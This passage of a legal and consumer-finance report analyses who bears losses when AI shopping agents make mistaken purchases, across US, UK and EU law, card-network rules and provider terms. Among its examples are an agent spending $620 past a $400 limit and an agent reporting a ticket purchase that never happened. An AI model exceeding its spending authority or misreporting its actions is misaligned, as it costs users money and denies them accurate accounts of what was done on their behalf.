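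Goodwin believes that the words "not accepted" give consumers more room to back out of an agent's purchase. A consumer who refuses delivery of the two unwanted blenders has not accepted them in the ordinary sense, and US sales law can treat a buyer as having rejected goods even when the buyer had no right to reject them. But the commentary's example is a buyer who refuses goods because they did not comply with the contract, and these blenders match the order exactly. An issuer that follows this example will find no error. The argument is worth making for an unopened parcel, but it probably fails, and it certainly fails once the consumer has used a blender.

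A billing dispute works as follows:

1. The consumer writes to the address the issuer gives for billing disputes. The notice must arrive within 60 days after the issuer sent the first statement showing the charge. For a statement sent on December 10, the deadline is February 8. Many issuers accept disputes by phone, but a call alone may not preserve the legal right.
2. The issuer acknowledges the notice within 30 days and resolves the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most.
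3. In the meantime, the consumer need not pay the disputed amount or the interest on it, and the issuer cannot report that amount as overdue.
4. If the issuer finds an error, it corrects the account. Otherwise it explains its decision in writing, and the consumer owes the money.

A separate rule lets the consumer raise most claims they have against the seller, including breach of contract, against the card issuer. The consumer must first try in good faith to settle with the seller. The purchase must also have cost more than $50 and taken place in the consumer's home state or within 100 miles of their home, though these two conditions don't apply in some cases, such as when the issuer controls the seller. Where an online purchase took place depends on state law, so it is hard to predict whether it will meet the location condition. The consumer can withhold only what they still owe on the purchase,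 so the rule doesn't help someone who has already paid the card bill. It has no 60-day deadline, so it can help a consumer who discovers a seller's breach late.

### Section 75 in the United Kingdom

British credit card holders have a stronger right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974. A consumer with a claim against a seller for breach of contract or misrepresentation has the same claim against the card issuer. The consumer does not have to approach the seller first or owe anything on the card, and can claim even if they paid only part of the price by card. The claim can exceed the price if the breach caused further losses.

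The item must have a cash price of more than £100 and no more than £30,000. A £620 hotel room qualifies. An order for two £90 blenders comes to £180 but doesn't qualify, because the limits apply to the price of each item.

The card must also have financed a transaction between the consumer and the seller, under arrangements between the issuer and that seller. It is normally enough that the issuer and seller belong to the same card network, but a claim can fail if the payment goes through another company. In *Steiner v National Westminster Bank* (2022), the High Court rejected a claim over a timeshare because the buyers' card payment had gone to a trustee company instead of the seller. In a 2005 case, however, the same court accepted that section 75 could apply when a firm of solicitors processed card payments for a car dealer.

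Whether an agent provider breaks the chain therefore depends on who takes the payment. If the agent enters the consumer's card number on the hotel's page, the hotel makes the sale and takes the payment, so the chain is intact. If the provider buys the room and resells it, the provider is the seller, and the consumer can hold the card issuer liable for the provider's breaches but probably not for the hotel's.

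The hardest case is a wallet that charges the consumer's card and then pays the hotel with a different one. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that Stripe completes agent purchases with a one-time virtual card, which merchants say is classed as commercial. The hotel may therefore be paid with a card other than the consumer's own. An issuer could cite *Steiner* and argue that it financed a payment to the wallet company, while the consumer could reply that the wallet only passed the money on to the hotel. No court seems to have decided this question for a purchase made by an AI agent. US law is clearer here, because the commentary generally applies the billing-error rules to purchases through a payment intermediary if the card was charged at the time of the purchase and for the same amount.

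Even an intact chain does not help with the original mistake, because a hotel that provides the room it sold has not broken its contract. A UK consumer might have a better claim through their payment for the agent. Suppose they bought a £200 annual subscription by credit card and the provider broke its contract by booking the wrong room. Section 75 would make the card issuer liable for the provider's breach, possibly including the £620. A subscription at £20 a month would probably fall below the price threshold. The claim also depends on what the provider promised, which may be very little under its terms.

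### From the complaint to the network's ruling

Chargebacks exist for debit cards as well as credit cards, and in the UK they cover purchases too cheap for section 75. A typical dispute goes through these stages:

1. The consumer complains to the issuer, which picks the reason code that best matches the complaint. The consumer may never see the code. For a Visa fraud claim, Elavon, a payment company that serves sellers, gives the time limit as 120 days from the transaction.
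2. The issuer usually credits the consumer provisionally and sends the dispute through the network. The seller's bank takes the money from the seller and normally charges a fee.
3. The seller accepts the loss or sends evidence. Against a claim of online fraud, Valitor, another payment company, lists personal details such as a name, address or email, along with all communication with the customer. Against a complaint about the goods, the seller would send the listing, the order confirmation and its return policy.
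4. The issuer reviews the evidence and either gives up or continues. In the fraud disputes that Elavon describes, the seller's bank has 30 days to contest the claim, the issuer has 30 days to respond, and the seller's bank has another 10 days to take the case to the network.
5. The network rules on the case. The losing bank pays fees that can reach several hundred dollars, so a dispute over $180 of blenders will rarely get this far.

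The deadlines are another reason to distinguish the two systems. A US consumer who misses the 60-day limit for a billing error may still be in time for a chargeback. For a service booked in advance, such as a hotel stay, some chargeback periods start only on the date the consumer expected to receive the service.

Chargeflow points out that when an agent places an order, the internet address and device data in the seller's records belong to the agent's platform, and there may be little browsing history to show that a person chose the product. But the name and delivery address are still the consumer's, which helps the seller rebut a claim that a thief placed the order.

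Visa has made some of this evidence easier to use. Under its Compelling Evidence 3.0 rule, a seller can defeat a claim of online fraud by matching the disputed order to at least two earlier purchases that the cardholder did not dispute. The earlier purchases must be 120 to 365 days old and share at least two details with the disputed one, including the internet address or the device. Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that Visa began to count purchases from several sellers on October 24, 2026. According to published summaries, it also began to count the consumer's login at an agent provider on that date. A consumer who has used the same agent for a year without complaint will therefore find it harder to claim that a thief placed the agent's latest order. The rule allocates the loss between the issuer and the seller and does not change the consumer's rights under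 Regulation Z.

These dispute rights are not available if the agent doesn't pay by card. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives the example of x402, a Coinbase system that lets agents pay in digital currency. x402 payments settle instantly, and neither buyer nor seller has a right to reverse them.

### Which reason code fits which mistake

Neither network's public dispute guide contains a reason code for agent mistakes, so issuers have to use codes written for human shoppers. For its newsletter *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This*, TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, checked Mastercard's guide as recently as the May 2026 edition. Several matches in the table below come from Chargeflow, and the assessments are predictions.

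| What happened | Nearest code, Visa / Mastercard | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the request and bought the wrong model or a non-refundable room | 13.3, not as described / 4853, cardholder dispute | No, if the listing was accurate |
| The agent exceeded the price limit | 10.4, online fraud / 4837, no cardholder authorization | Doubtful, because the consumer gave the agent the card |
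| The agent submitted the same order twice | 12.6.1, duplicate processing / 4834, processing error | No, if the store received two orders |
| The store charged twice for one order | The same codes | Yes |
| The agent made a poor choice from a vague request | 13.3 / 4853 | No |
| The page called a non-refundable room refundable | 13.5, misrepresentation, or 13.3 / 4853 | Yes |
| A thief took over the agent | 10.4 / 4837 | Yes |
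| The warehouse sent the wrong blender | 13.3 / 4853 | Yes |
| A subscription continued after the consumer cancelled it | 13.2, cancelled recurring payment / 4841 | Yes, if the consumer cancelled with the seller or the issuer |

Chargeflow classifies purchases over the limit under the fraud codes and wrong variants under "not as described". This is a reasonable forecast of how issuers will treat such disputes, but it doesn't mean that the consumer should win them. Code 13.3 is for goods that don't match the seller's description, and if an agent orders the wrong blender, the blender can still match its description. No code properly covers a misread instruction, a double order by the agent or a poor choice from a vague request, because the seller did nothing wrong.

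Visa's code 13.7, which covers cancelled purchases, might help even when the listing was accurate. Under it, a seller that refuses a refund must be able to show that it properly disclosed its cancellation policy. A consumer could argue that the hotel disclosed its policy only to software, and the hotel would reply that the agent accepted it. Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026) argues more broadly that Visa's agent rules place an intermediary in the sale, while most consumer regulation still assumes that the seller and the consumer deal directly. Goodwin advises sellers to show the user their terms before the agent completes the purchase. That would protect the seller in a dispute and give the consumer a chance to notice the word "non-refundable".

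### What the networks' rules say about AI agents

Card rules traditionally recognize two kinds of payment, those the cardholder takes part in and those a seller charges to a stored card under an earlier agreement. FBT Gibbons explains that a purchase fits neither kind when an agent waits three weeks for a price to fall and then buys from a store the consumer has never used.

Visa addressed agents directly in its April 2026 rules, which apply to registered agent providers. Chargeflow has summarized the October 24 edition:

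- The provider must obtain the cardholder's consent and check their identity before it stores a card. The cardholder's instructions must have an expiry date.
- The agent may buy only within the criteria the cardholder has set, and must pay with a token issued for the purpose.
- An order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days after the payment is processed.
- Repeat purchases need the cardholder's consent, which lasts until the cardholder changes or cancels it or it expires.
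- Under rule 4.1.23.10, the cardholder is responsible for any action the agent provider takes, as if the cardholder had made the payment.

Chargeflow adds that the rules set no special procedure for agent disputes and don't specify how much weight issuers should give the clause on cardholder responsibility. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes similar wording, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The public edition of the rule book omits some proprietary and security rules, so banks may have guidance that isn't public.

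Visa's rules require agents to stay within the cardholder's criteria, so if an agent told to spend at most $400 pays $620, the provider has apparently broken them. Yet the clause makes the cardholder responsible for the payment. Visa can disqualify the provider from its program, but that does not refund the $220 difference, and the cardholder can't enforce a contract between other companies.

The clause probably changes little for ordinary mistakes in the United States, because apparent authority leads to the same result. It could matter more if an issuer relied on it after a criminal hijacked a registered agent. But federal law caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use, and a network's contract with banks cannot raise that cap. In the UK, the clause cannot remove a section 75 claim against the issuer.

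If an agent books in January for a stay in August, a provider that keeps records for only 120 days may have deleted the confirmation by the time the guest discovers a problem. TinyFish's *The Dispute File Is the Spec* recommends that agents also save the seller's refund terms at the time of purchase, because those terms may later change or disappear.

Mastercard's public processing rules do not mention AI agents, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard handles them through its Agent Pay program, which registers agents and gives them their own payment tokens. If a cardholder disputes an agent's choice, Mastercard's existing dispute codes apply by inference. American Express offers some cover for errors made by registered agents. Worldpay's *Agentic Commerce Liability Is Still Being Written* concludes that how sellers, issuers and agent platforms split losses remains largely unresolved, except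 in cases of straightforward fraud.

Some issuers have instead blocked agents from using their cards. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan blocks purchases when a customer has given the agent a card number, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

### When the issuer bears the loss from fraud

Sellers normally bear the loss when a thief uses a stolen card number online. The loss moves to the card issuer if it authenticated the buyer, usually through a system called 3-D Secure. During checkout, the issuer examines up to 150 pieces of data about the device and its user. If something looks odd, it asks for further proof, such as a code sent to the cardholder's phone.

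This system can block an agent's purchase because the agent doesn't behave like a human shopper. FBT Gibbons describes an agent that connects from a data center, touches no screen and has no typing rhythm. The issuer asks for a code that the agent cannot receive, so the purchase times out. A seller that wants business from agents may skip the check and accept the risk of fraud.

The networks' agent programs are meant to provide another form of proof. The consumer can approve the agent's payment with a passkey, a login method that typically uses their phone's fingerprint or face check, and the payment carries a token tied to the agent. Visa says that passkeys secured every transaction in its European trial program, Agentic Ready, and that they support compliance with the EU's strong authentication rules. Four sellers and more than 30 issuers had taken part by July 2026, according to TinyFish.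 Chargeflow expects the issuer to bear most fraud losses on such payments, but warns that an agent's signature alone does not shift liability.

This shift covers only fraud. If the consumer admits that their agent placed the order and complains about the blender, the seller still has to answer the dispute. An issuer that would bear a fraud loss itself has more reason to question the consumer's claim. A fingerprint approval makes the claim easier to question, since it is strong evidence that the cardholder agreed to at least what the screen showed.

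### Dispute ratios and the fear of false claims

A seller that loses a dispute loses the price, pays a fee whether or not the claim was fair, and may already have shipped the goods. Research that Mastercard commissioned projects 286 million chargebacks worldwide in 2026, costing sellers $36.9 billion, or about $129 per chargeback. Mastercard sells tools to prevent disputes, so it benefits from high estimates.

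The networks also penalize sellers with too many disputes. Visa adds a seller's fraud reports and disputes together and divides the total by the seller's online Visa sales, so a fraud claim that becomes a chargeback can count twice. According to Chargeflow, the limit in most regions has been 1.5% since April 2026, and it applies only to sellers with a combined total of at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month. Mastercard's program applies to sellers with at least 100 chargebacks a month and a chargeback ratio of at least 1.5%. A seller that stays above the limits can face fines, and its payment processor may drop it. Neither network makes an exception for orders placed by agents.

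Let *s* be the share of a store's orders that agents place, *a* the dispute rate on those orders and *b* the rate on all others. The store's overall dispute rate is

*s* · *a* + (1 − *s*) · *b*.

Chargeflow gives a hypothetical example in which customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders (*b*) and 6% of agent orders (*a*). The store's overall dispute rate would reach 1.5% once agents placed one in six of its orders. If agents placed 1% of orders, which is more than their share of US purchases over Black Friday weekend, the overall rate would be only about 0.65%. So even if agent orders were disputed ten times as often as ordinary ones, they would not yet be a problem for most stores.

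Sellers' lawyers worry most about customers who regret a purchase and blame the agent. Goodwin calls this "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute". Agents are meant to save people from deliberating, so a customer may not think about a product until it arrives. The closest available grounds for a dispute are then "not accepted" or "not as described". *Agentic Commerce*, by Chargebacks911, another company that handles disputes for sellers, describes a customer who does not feel fully responsible because the agent made the choice.

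The worry is reasonable, but these accounts come from advisers and vendors to the payments industry, and none gives a figure for how many disputes over agent purchases are false. They also tend to conflate changes of mind with agent errors. A consumer who asked for a red blazer and no longer likes red has changed their mind, but one who asked for a refundable room under $400 and got a non-refundable one for $620 never wanted that purchase. The two cases look the same to the seller, because both customers received what the order specified.

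The dispute system also makes it hard for an honest consumer to give the right reason. No reason code means "my agent bought the wrong thing", and the issuer, not the consumer, usually picks the code. Some people will report fraud because they do not recognize the store's name on the statement and do not know that their agent shopped there. Chargeflow accepts that many of these disputes stem from confusion. It suggests that sellers name the agent in the confirmation message, and notes that an early refund often costs a seller less than a dispute. Consumers who know what happened should not report fraud, partly because the issuer will usually cancel the card.

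Sellers can still fairly complain that when a chargeback succeeds over an agent's mistake, a hotel that described its room accurately pays for an error in someone else's software. Chargebacks involve only the issuer and the seller's bank, so the agent provider usually isn't a party to the dispute.

### The hotel room and the blenders by credit card

The table shows how the three routes apply to both examples. For the UK, the assumptions are that the prices are the same in pounds and that the seller took the payment directly.

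| What happened | US law | UK section 75 | Chargeback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent booked an accurately described non-refundable room for $620 | Consumer probably bears $620 | No claim, because the hotel broke no promise | Hotel should win |
| The page called the same room refundable | Probably a billing error | Good claim | Consumer should win |
| The agent ordered two blenders of the wrong model, and two arrived | Probably no right, though refusing delivery gives an argument | No claim | Store should win |
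| The agent ordered one blender, and the store sent and charged for two | Billing error of $90 | No claim, because each blender cost less than £100 | Consumer should recover $90 |
| A thief took over the agent and booked the room | Consumer bears at most $50, usually nothing | Payment law applies instead | Seller or issuer bears the loss |

If the misdescribed room is in a hotel 2,000 miles away, the consumer may be too far from the sale to raise the hotel's breach against a US issuer. The billing-error rule has no distance condition, but the issuer must receive notice within 60 days of the statement. A consumer who books in January for August and asks about a refund in July will have missed that deadline and would have to rely on a chargeback. They would also need a copy of the page as it looked in January, though the agent may be the only one that viewed it.

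## Cancelling the order or sending the goods back

Consumers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days for any reason, so they don't have to show that an AI agent made a mistake. Someone whose agent ordered two unwanted blenders can return them for little more than the cost of postage. But the right does not cover hotel rooms, travel or events for fixed dates, so consumers usually can't use it to cancel a purchase like the $620 booking. The United States has no general right to cancel an online purchase, though airlines must offer a short grace period on many tickets and most large stores accept returns voluntarily.

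### How the 14-day right works

The right to cancel comes from the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, and the UK has nearly the same rule in its Consumer Contracts Regulations. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, describes it in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) as a right to cancel "for any reason without justification to the seller". If the law treats the agent as the consumer's tool, the consumer is the buyer and should have this right even though software placed the order. The seller must be a business, however, so the right doesn't apply if the agent buys from a private individual on a marketplace.

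Suppose the blenders cost €180 plus €6 for standard delivery, and arrive on December 1:

1. The consumer tells the seller by December 15 that they are cancelling. Any clear statement will do, but the consumer should keep a copy, because they may have to prove that they sent it.
2. The consumer sends the blenders back within 14 days of that message. They pay the return postage unless the seller agreed to pay it or failed to warn them about it.
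3. The seller refunds the full €186. An EU seller has 14 days from the cancellation, but can wait until the blenders arrive or the consumer proves they are on their way. In the UK, the 14 days normally start at that point.

If return postage costs €10, that is all the consumer pays to undo a €180 mistake. Some purchases cost more to undo. If the agent paid extra for express delivery, the seller keeps the extra. If it bought a blender from another continent because it was cheapest there, return postage might cost nearly as much as the blender. The consumer can inspect the goods as they would in a shop, but if they use the blender to make soup, the seller can deduct the lost value from the refund.

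If a seller never tells the consumer about the right to cancel, the consumer has up to 12 more months to use it. Sellers usually include this information in the order confirmation. If the confirmation goes to an email address that only the agent reads, the consumer could argue that the longer period applies. The seller would reply that the consumer's own agent supplied the address.

Since June 19, 2026, businesses that sell to EU consumers online have also had to provide a withdrawal function, typically a button labeled "withdraw from contract here". It must be easy to find and stay available throughout the cancellation period. The consumer identifies the order, which may require getting the order number from the agent, and confirms the cancellation with a second button. They then receive an acknowledgment showing the date and time, which they can use as proof that they cancelled. The UK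 has no equivalent requirement for ordinary purchases.

An agent could use the function to cancel its own mistaken order, if the site allows it access. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) describes a proposal by Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, to give agents standard software interfaces for purchases and withdrawals, so that they would not have to find and press buttons designed for people.

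The right to cancel is less useful for services, because the 14 days start when the agent makes the contract. A consumer will notice an unwanted blender when it is delivered, but may not notice an unwanted online course until the card statement arrives, which could be after the 14 days have ended. If they asked for the service to start immediately, they may also have to pay for the part they received.

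For downloads and streaming, the consumer can lose the right to cancel as soon as the supply begins, if they expressly agreed to this. Sellers usually ask for that agreement with a checkbox, and an agent may well tick it to complete the order. Whether the consumer has then "expressly" agreed is uncertain.

### Why most bookings are excluded

The right does not apply to holiday accommodation, car hire, catering or leisure activities if the contract sets a date or period for them. Passenger transport, including flights and trains, falls outside almost all of the directive. The right also does not cover goods made to order, food that spoils quickly, or sealed hygiene products that the buyer has opened. If an agent orders too many tomatoes, the consumer therefore can't send them back under this right, although the loss is small.

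According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, bookings are excluded because the business sets capacity aside for them. A store can usually resell a returned blender, but a hotel may not find another guest after a cancellation, and it can't sell the room once the night has passed.

Consumers who book through an intermediary don't necessarily gain a right to cancel. In *CTS Eventim* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that the exclusion can cover concert tickets bought from a ticket agency, as long as the organizer would bear the financial risk of the buyer cancelling. An AI agent provider that resold hotel rooms could rely on the same reasoning if the hotel would bear that risk.

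Package holidays are a partial exception. If the agent books a flight and hotel as a package, the consumer can cancel before departure for an appropriate fee. The fee must reflect what the organizer saves and can earn by reselling, so it might be small months ahead but close to the full price the day before departure.

For a hotel room booked on its own, the consumer has only the cancellation rights that the hotel chooses to offer. By overlooking the word "refundable" in the consumer's instructions, the agent therefore gave up the only protection the consumer could have had.

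### The order button when no person presses it

EU and UK law might still release a consumer from a hotel booking if the seller handled the ordering process badly. Sellers must state the product's main characteristics and total price before the consumer orders. They must also make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay, and any order button must make that obligation clear, for example with the words "Buy now".

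If a hotel doesn't disclose a mandatory resort charge, the consumer generally doesn't have to pay it, but the booking stands. If the hotel doesn't obtain a proper acknowledgment of the duty to pay, the consumer isn't bound by the booking at all. The second rule is therefore more useful to a guest with a non-refundable room.

The Court of Justice applied the rule on order buttons to a hotel in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022). A guest had reserved four double rooms through Booking.com by pressing a button whose German label meant "complete booking", but never arrived, and the hotel charged €2,240. The court held that only the words on the button counted, not the rest of the order process. It left the German court to decide whether people necessarily associate "booking" with an obligation to pay. If they do not, the hotel could lose the €2,240 because of the wording of a button on Booking.com's website.

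If an AI agent presses a properly labeled button on the hotel's own page, the hotel has the better argument. It used the required words, and the agent's click probably counts as the consumer's. The consumer can object that the rule requires an acknowledgment from the consumer and no person gave one. But the rule protects people who don't realize a click will cost them money, and someone who sends an agent to book a hotel room knows they will have to pay. The objection is stronger if the agent was looking for a free trial but ordered a paid subscription.

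The hotel's position is weaker when the consumer buys inside a chat assistant. The agent provider designs the button there, and if it labels it only "Confirm", the hotel may have the same problem as the hotel in *Fuhrmann-2*. The position is weaker still if the agent sends the order through a protocol without asking anyone, because there is no button and nobody acknowledges anything at the time of the order. A court might accept the consumer's original instruction as an acknowledgment, or it might release the consumer from the contract. No court seems to have decided the point.

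CMS doubts that the UK rules make sense for agents that buy on high-level instructions alone. It suggests that regulators might accept a purchase in which the consumer never saw the required information, provided the retailer gave it to the consumer's personal agent. That would be fair to the retailer, but it would leave the consumer with no protection when the agent receives the information and ignores it, as happened with the hotel room.

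These duties fall on the seller, but CMS warns that a provider may commit an unfair commercial practice if its agent's design prevents sellers from meeting them. It advises providers to show consumers the seller's information, ask for confirmation, and label the payment button clearly. A provider that quotes a product and its price must also mention any right to cancel.

### What the UK and EU authorities have said

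The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, published guidance for businesses and a research paper on AI agents on March 9, 2026. The guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), includes processing refunds among its examples of how businesses use agents. Consumer law applies to what an AI agent does just as it applies to human conduct, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). A store is therefore still responsible if its refund agent rejects a valid cancellation.

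The guidance is mostly about agents that businesses use to deal with customers, so it is less helpful on agents that consumers use to buy from businesses. The research paper is more relevant because the risks it covers include people delegating purchases that they can no longer easily scrutinize, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*. Reed Smith also notes that the CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) takes the two documents as a sign that the CMA will pay closer attention to enforcement in this area. On October 30, 2026, the CMA and other UK regulators followed with a joint statement on protecting people and businesses in an "agentic AI economy", according to the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* page.

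The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on November 11, would turn the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices into a regulation and add duties for digital markets. A companion directive would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, mainly to reduce paperwork for businesses.

Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act covers shopping agents. According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a Legal 500 article by the law firm William Fry, consumers first using an agent would have to choose one of three settings: confirm every contract, confirm only contracts that meet criteria they set, or confirm none. They could change the setting at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to state basic information, including the price and the seller's identity (Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*). The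 definition of a shopping agent may also cover simple rule-based tools, such as one that buys a product when its price drops.

A consumer who asked to confirm any booking over $400 could stop the $620 booking. As with a payment limit, the agent would still book a cheaper non-refundable room unless it also let the consumer set a rule about refunds. A consumer who chose the third setting would not see either booking before it was made. According to the recitals, even these consumers keep their ordinary rights, but those rights do not include cancelling a hotel booking.

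A clause on conflicts of interest could make a bigger difference to bookings. If the provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, its agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. Travel sites commonly earn much of their income from hotel commissions. An agent funded the same way would always have to ask before booking a room that earns it commission, while an agent funded only by subscriptions could book the room without asking. Dolejš reports that Busch, whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, says the disclosure duty is meant to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents".

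The proposal is based on the premise that the agent acts for the consumer. Legal 500 compares this premise to an August 2026 ruling in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, in which a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction against the Comet shopping agent. The court found, on the evidence so far, that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems.

Article 27 may help consumers less, because it would relax information duties when both buyer and seller use automated systems. That is sensible if the agent passes the important facts on to its user. If it doesn't, the seller is responsible for less even though the consumer is no better informed.

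The proposal also covers free trials, which would become paid contracts only if the consumer expressly confirmed this at the end, according to *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert comments (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026). This would protect someone whose agent signed them up and didn't cancel. Busch regrets that the rule doesn't extend to trials that cost a token amount, such as one euro.

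None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states have not taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Under the published timetable, the act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the act would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

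### Cancelling in the United States

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three days to cancel, but it applies mainly to sales made at the buyer's home or at temporary locations such as hotel conference rooms. It does not cover purchases made entirely online. Another of the commission's rules lets online buyers cancel for a full refund if the seller can't ship on time, so it helps with an agent's mistake only if the order also happens to be delayed.

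The best-known exception is for airline tickets. Under Department of Transportation rules, airlines must let customers either cancel a reservation without penalty for 24 hours or hold it at the quoted price for 24 hours without paying. The rule covers non-refundable tickets too, but it has several conditions:

- The customer must book at least seven days before departure.
- The customer must book directly with the airline. Online travel agencies don't have to offer the same terms, though many do.
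- The airline chooses which of the two options to offer. If it offers only the free hold and the agent pays immediately, the customer has no right to a refund.

If an agent books the wrong date at 11 p.m., the user has until 11 p.m. the next day to notice. Getting the money back may depend on whether the agent used the airline's own site and sent a clear notification, and the user may not have thought to ask for either.

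California has a similar rule for accommodation. Since July 2024, guests have generally been able to cancel a hotel or short-term rental in the state without penalty within 24 hours of confirmation, if they booked at least 72 hours before check-in. If the $620 room is in San Diego and the consumer reads the confirmation email that evening, they can probably get a full refund. They would not have this right if the room were in Paris.

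For most goods, Americans depend on the store's own return policy. These policies are often generous, and some allow more than the 14 days that European law requires. But a store can charge a restocking fee or mark an item "final sale". Some states protect buyers when a store doesn't disclose its policy. In California, for example, a buyer can generally return goods within 30 days if the store failed to display a restrictive policy properly. An agent that compares only prices may choose the store with the worst return terms, because sellers can charge less when they don't take goods back.

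The table shows what the consumer can cancel without proving that anyone made a mistake.

| Purchase | EU and UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Two blenders | Yes, within 14 days of delivery, usually at the cost of return postage | Only if the store's policy allows it |
| Non-refundable hotel room | No | Usually no, but often within 24 hours in California |
| Flight | No | Often within 24 hours, if booked directly and at least seven days ahead |
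| Hire car or concert ticket for a fixed date | No | Usually no |
| Fresh groceries | No | Only if the store's policy allows it |
| Online course | Usually, within 14 days of purchase | Only if the seller's policy allows it |

### What sellers could fairly say

Cancellation rights are weakest where an agent's mistakes are likely to cost most. A consumer who can return a blender for any reason may be unable to cancel a holiday for a refund. The agents that Li and colleagues tested did worse on bookings than on retail tasks, and the average travel order on Forter's network cost more than twice as much as the average agent order.

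A hotel could fairly answer that it did not choose the agent, and that it charges less for non-refundable rooms because it can rely on the income. If guests could cancel these rooms whenever they blamed an agent, the hotel would have to raise the price for everyone or stop offering them. It would also have no way to tell whether the agent had made a mistake or the guest had found a cheaper room.

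Hotels have a good reason to stop guests cancelling the night before, when the room may go unsold, but only a weak reason to refuse a short grace period after booking. A hotel that gets a room back the day after the booking, with weeks left to sell it, has lost very little. Airlines and Californian hotels already offer a grace period, and their rules also cover people who typed the wrong date themselves, so nobody has to argue about what the agent did.

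Stores can also fairly complain that they can't charge an EU or UK consumer for cancelling, even when the listing was accurate and the agent picked the wrong model. They refund the original delivery cost and may have to sell an opened blender at a discount. If agents cause many more returns, stores may stop offering free return postage, or may refuse orders from agents that send back too much.

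## What the company behind the agent owes

When an agent misreads a clear instruction, its provider is usually the only company that did anything wrong, so it seems the natural one to ask for a refund. But providers' terms tend to make the user responsible for whatever the agent buys, and US law offers few good claims for a purely financial loss. The consumer may do better with the guarantee American Express has announced for mistakes by registered agents. Consumer protection law may also help, as US regulators used it to win refunds from Apple, Google and Amazon after children bought things without their parents' consent.

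### What the terms promise

OpenAI, Stripe and Robinhood all hold users responsible for agents' mistaken orders in their terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover dots, the company's always-on agents. OpenAI updated these terms on November 13, 2026, the day it launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay by card. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* cover its Link wallet, which Meta's Muse uses. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* quotes the terms of Robinhood, a brokerage app that launched agentic trading and an agentic credit card in May.

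| Company | Decisive words | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf" | Report errors promptly to the bank or payment provider |
| Stripe | "You, and not Stripe, are responsible for the purchases you make" | Ask the seller, who is responsible for returns and most refunds |
| Robinhood | The user assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent" | Set spending limits on a separate account and switch the agent off |

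OpenAI also expects users to give clear instructions, set suitable limits, review what the agent does and monitor their accounts. The advice is sensible, but the section on agents doesn't promise a refund even to someone who follows all of it.

Robinhood's wording probably has more to do with trades than with shopping. If a brokerage accepted this risk, customers could keep the trades that made money and blame the agent for the rest. This problem is much weaker for hotel rooms and blenders, which people rarely resell at a profit.

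OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, provide the service "as is" and don't promise accuracy. They cap OpenAI's total liability at

max($100, *P*),

where *P* is what the user paid for the service in the 12 months before the liability arose. Someone who paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240. To recover the full $620 for the hotel room, the user would need to have paid about $52 a month.

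The terms also exclude "consequential" damages, which could matter more than the cap. OpenAI could argue that it sold only access to software, and that the money wasted on a room is a consequence of the software's mistake. The user would reply that the service included booking the room, so the loss is direct.

The exclusion is a bigger obstacle when the agent makes no purchase. Chana Schoenberger, editor-in-chief of American Banker, asked a conference panel what happens if an agent reports that it has bought a plane ticket, but the passenger finds at the airport that there isn't one. The passenger has no payment to dispute and no order to cancel. If a replacement ticket costs $500 more, only the agent provider could owe them the difference, and that looks very much like a consequential loss.

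These limits apply only as far as the law allows. California law, which governs OpenAI's terms, does not let a company escape liability for fraud or deliberate harm, but few agent mistakes involve either.

### Guarantees against an agent's mistakes

On April 14, 2026, American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which it called the first such commitment in the industry. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets these conditions:

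- The customer uses a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent, a verified record of what the customer wanted.
- The purchase deviates from that intent.
- The customer has started a return with the seller, where a return is possible.

American Express would then cover the whole charge and other reasonable costs that the mistake directly caused. For the hotel room, that means $620, not just the $220 above the limit. The published summary doesn't include a maximum payment, but American Express can change the terms at any time.

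Few people can have used the protection yet. In April, American Express described it as a future benefit. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published on November 12, lists it as the only protection a credit card provider currently offers against incorrect AI purchases. The first agent product to connect to the American Express kit, ChatGPT Wallet, launched the next day, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

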